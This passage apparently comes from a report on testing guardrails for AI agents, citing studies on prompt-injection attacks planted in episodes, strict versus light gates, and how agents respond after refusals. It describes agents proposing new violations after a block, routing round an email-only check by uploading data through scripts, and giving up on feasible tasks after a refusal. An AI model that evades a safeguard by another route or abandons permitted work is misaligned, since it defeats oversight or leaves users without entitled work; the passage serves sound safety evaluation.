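The company might test the leaked-data check on last year's emails and count its mistakes. Ray shows that these error rates may not predict how the check will perform in use, because an agent may behave differently after a refusal. For example, two agents could behave identically when nothing blocks them, and their checks could have identical error rates, but after a block one agent stops safely while the other proposes a new violation. Recordings made without blocking are the same for both agents, so the company cannot determine from them which agent it has.

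Ray also tested an agent built on a small model, with seven billion parameters, in 949 episodes containing planted text meant to take it over. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of 560 episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. With a lighter gate, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

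Ray then reran 389 of the episodes to compare each one with and without a gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off, and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to refusals that sent the agent down a different route. Some may have been due to chance, because the number of successful attacks on these episodes fell from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated the runs without a gate. The agent was also far weaker than current agents, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

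What the host tells the agent after a refusal strongly affects whether the agent goes back to following the rule. In the tests of 38 rules, Zheng and colleagues also ran ActPlane without explanations, so the agent received only a generic denial. ActPlane detected about as many violations as it did with explanations, but the agent went back to following the rule after 31.4% of them, compared with 97.7% when it received a reason and a suggested remedy. However, there were 18 mistakes with explanations on the 76 histories that obeyed the rule, compared with one without them, probably because the agent also followed mistaken advice.

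Effects on useful work also vary. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of formally verified rules for tool calls, blocking without feedback lowered success on retail tasks by 8.6 percentage points but changed it by less than one point in two other areas. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that guardrails learned from a coding agent's past mistakes made it lose useful work in 55 of 300 runs, and that the main remaining problem is agents giving up on feasible tasks after a refusal. Hong and colleagues, however, found that checks written in code left task completion unchanged or improved it. They suggest that a clear refusal leads the agent to try a safe alternative when it would otherwise have finished with a wrong result.

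Recorded runs are still adequate for some checks. *SafeMCP* (2026) uses them for guardrails that end the run at the first refusal, since nothing the agent would have done next can matter. Claude Code normally tells the model why an action was refused and lets it continue, so its checks need live tests. *OSGuard* (2026) describes both methods for the same guardrail, first scoring its decisions on single actions and then letting a blocked agent revise its proposal. Ray recommends running the same tasks with and without the check, and reporting completed tasks as well as attacks.

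A live test of the leaked-data check would show whether the assistant responds to a refused email by removing the personal data, abandoning the email, or trying to send the data another way. If the assistant can run scripts, it might upload the data directly, and a check that covers only the email tool would miss the attempt.
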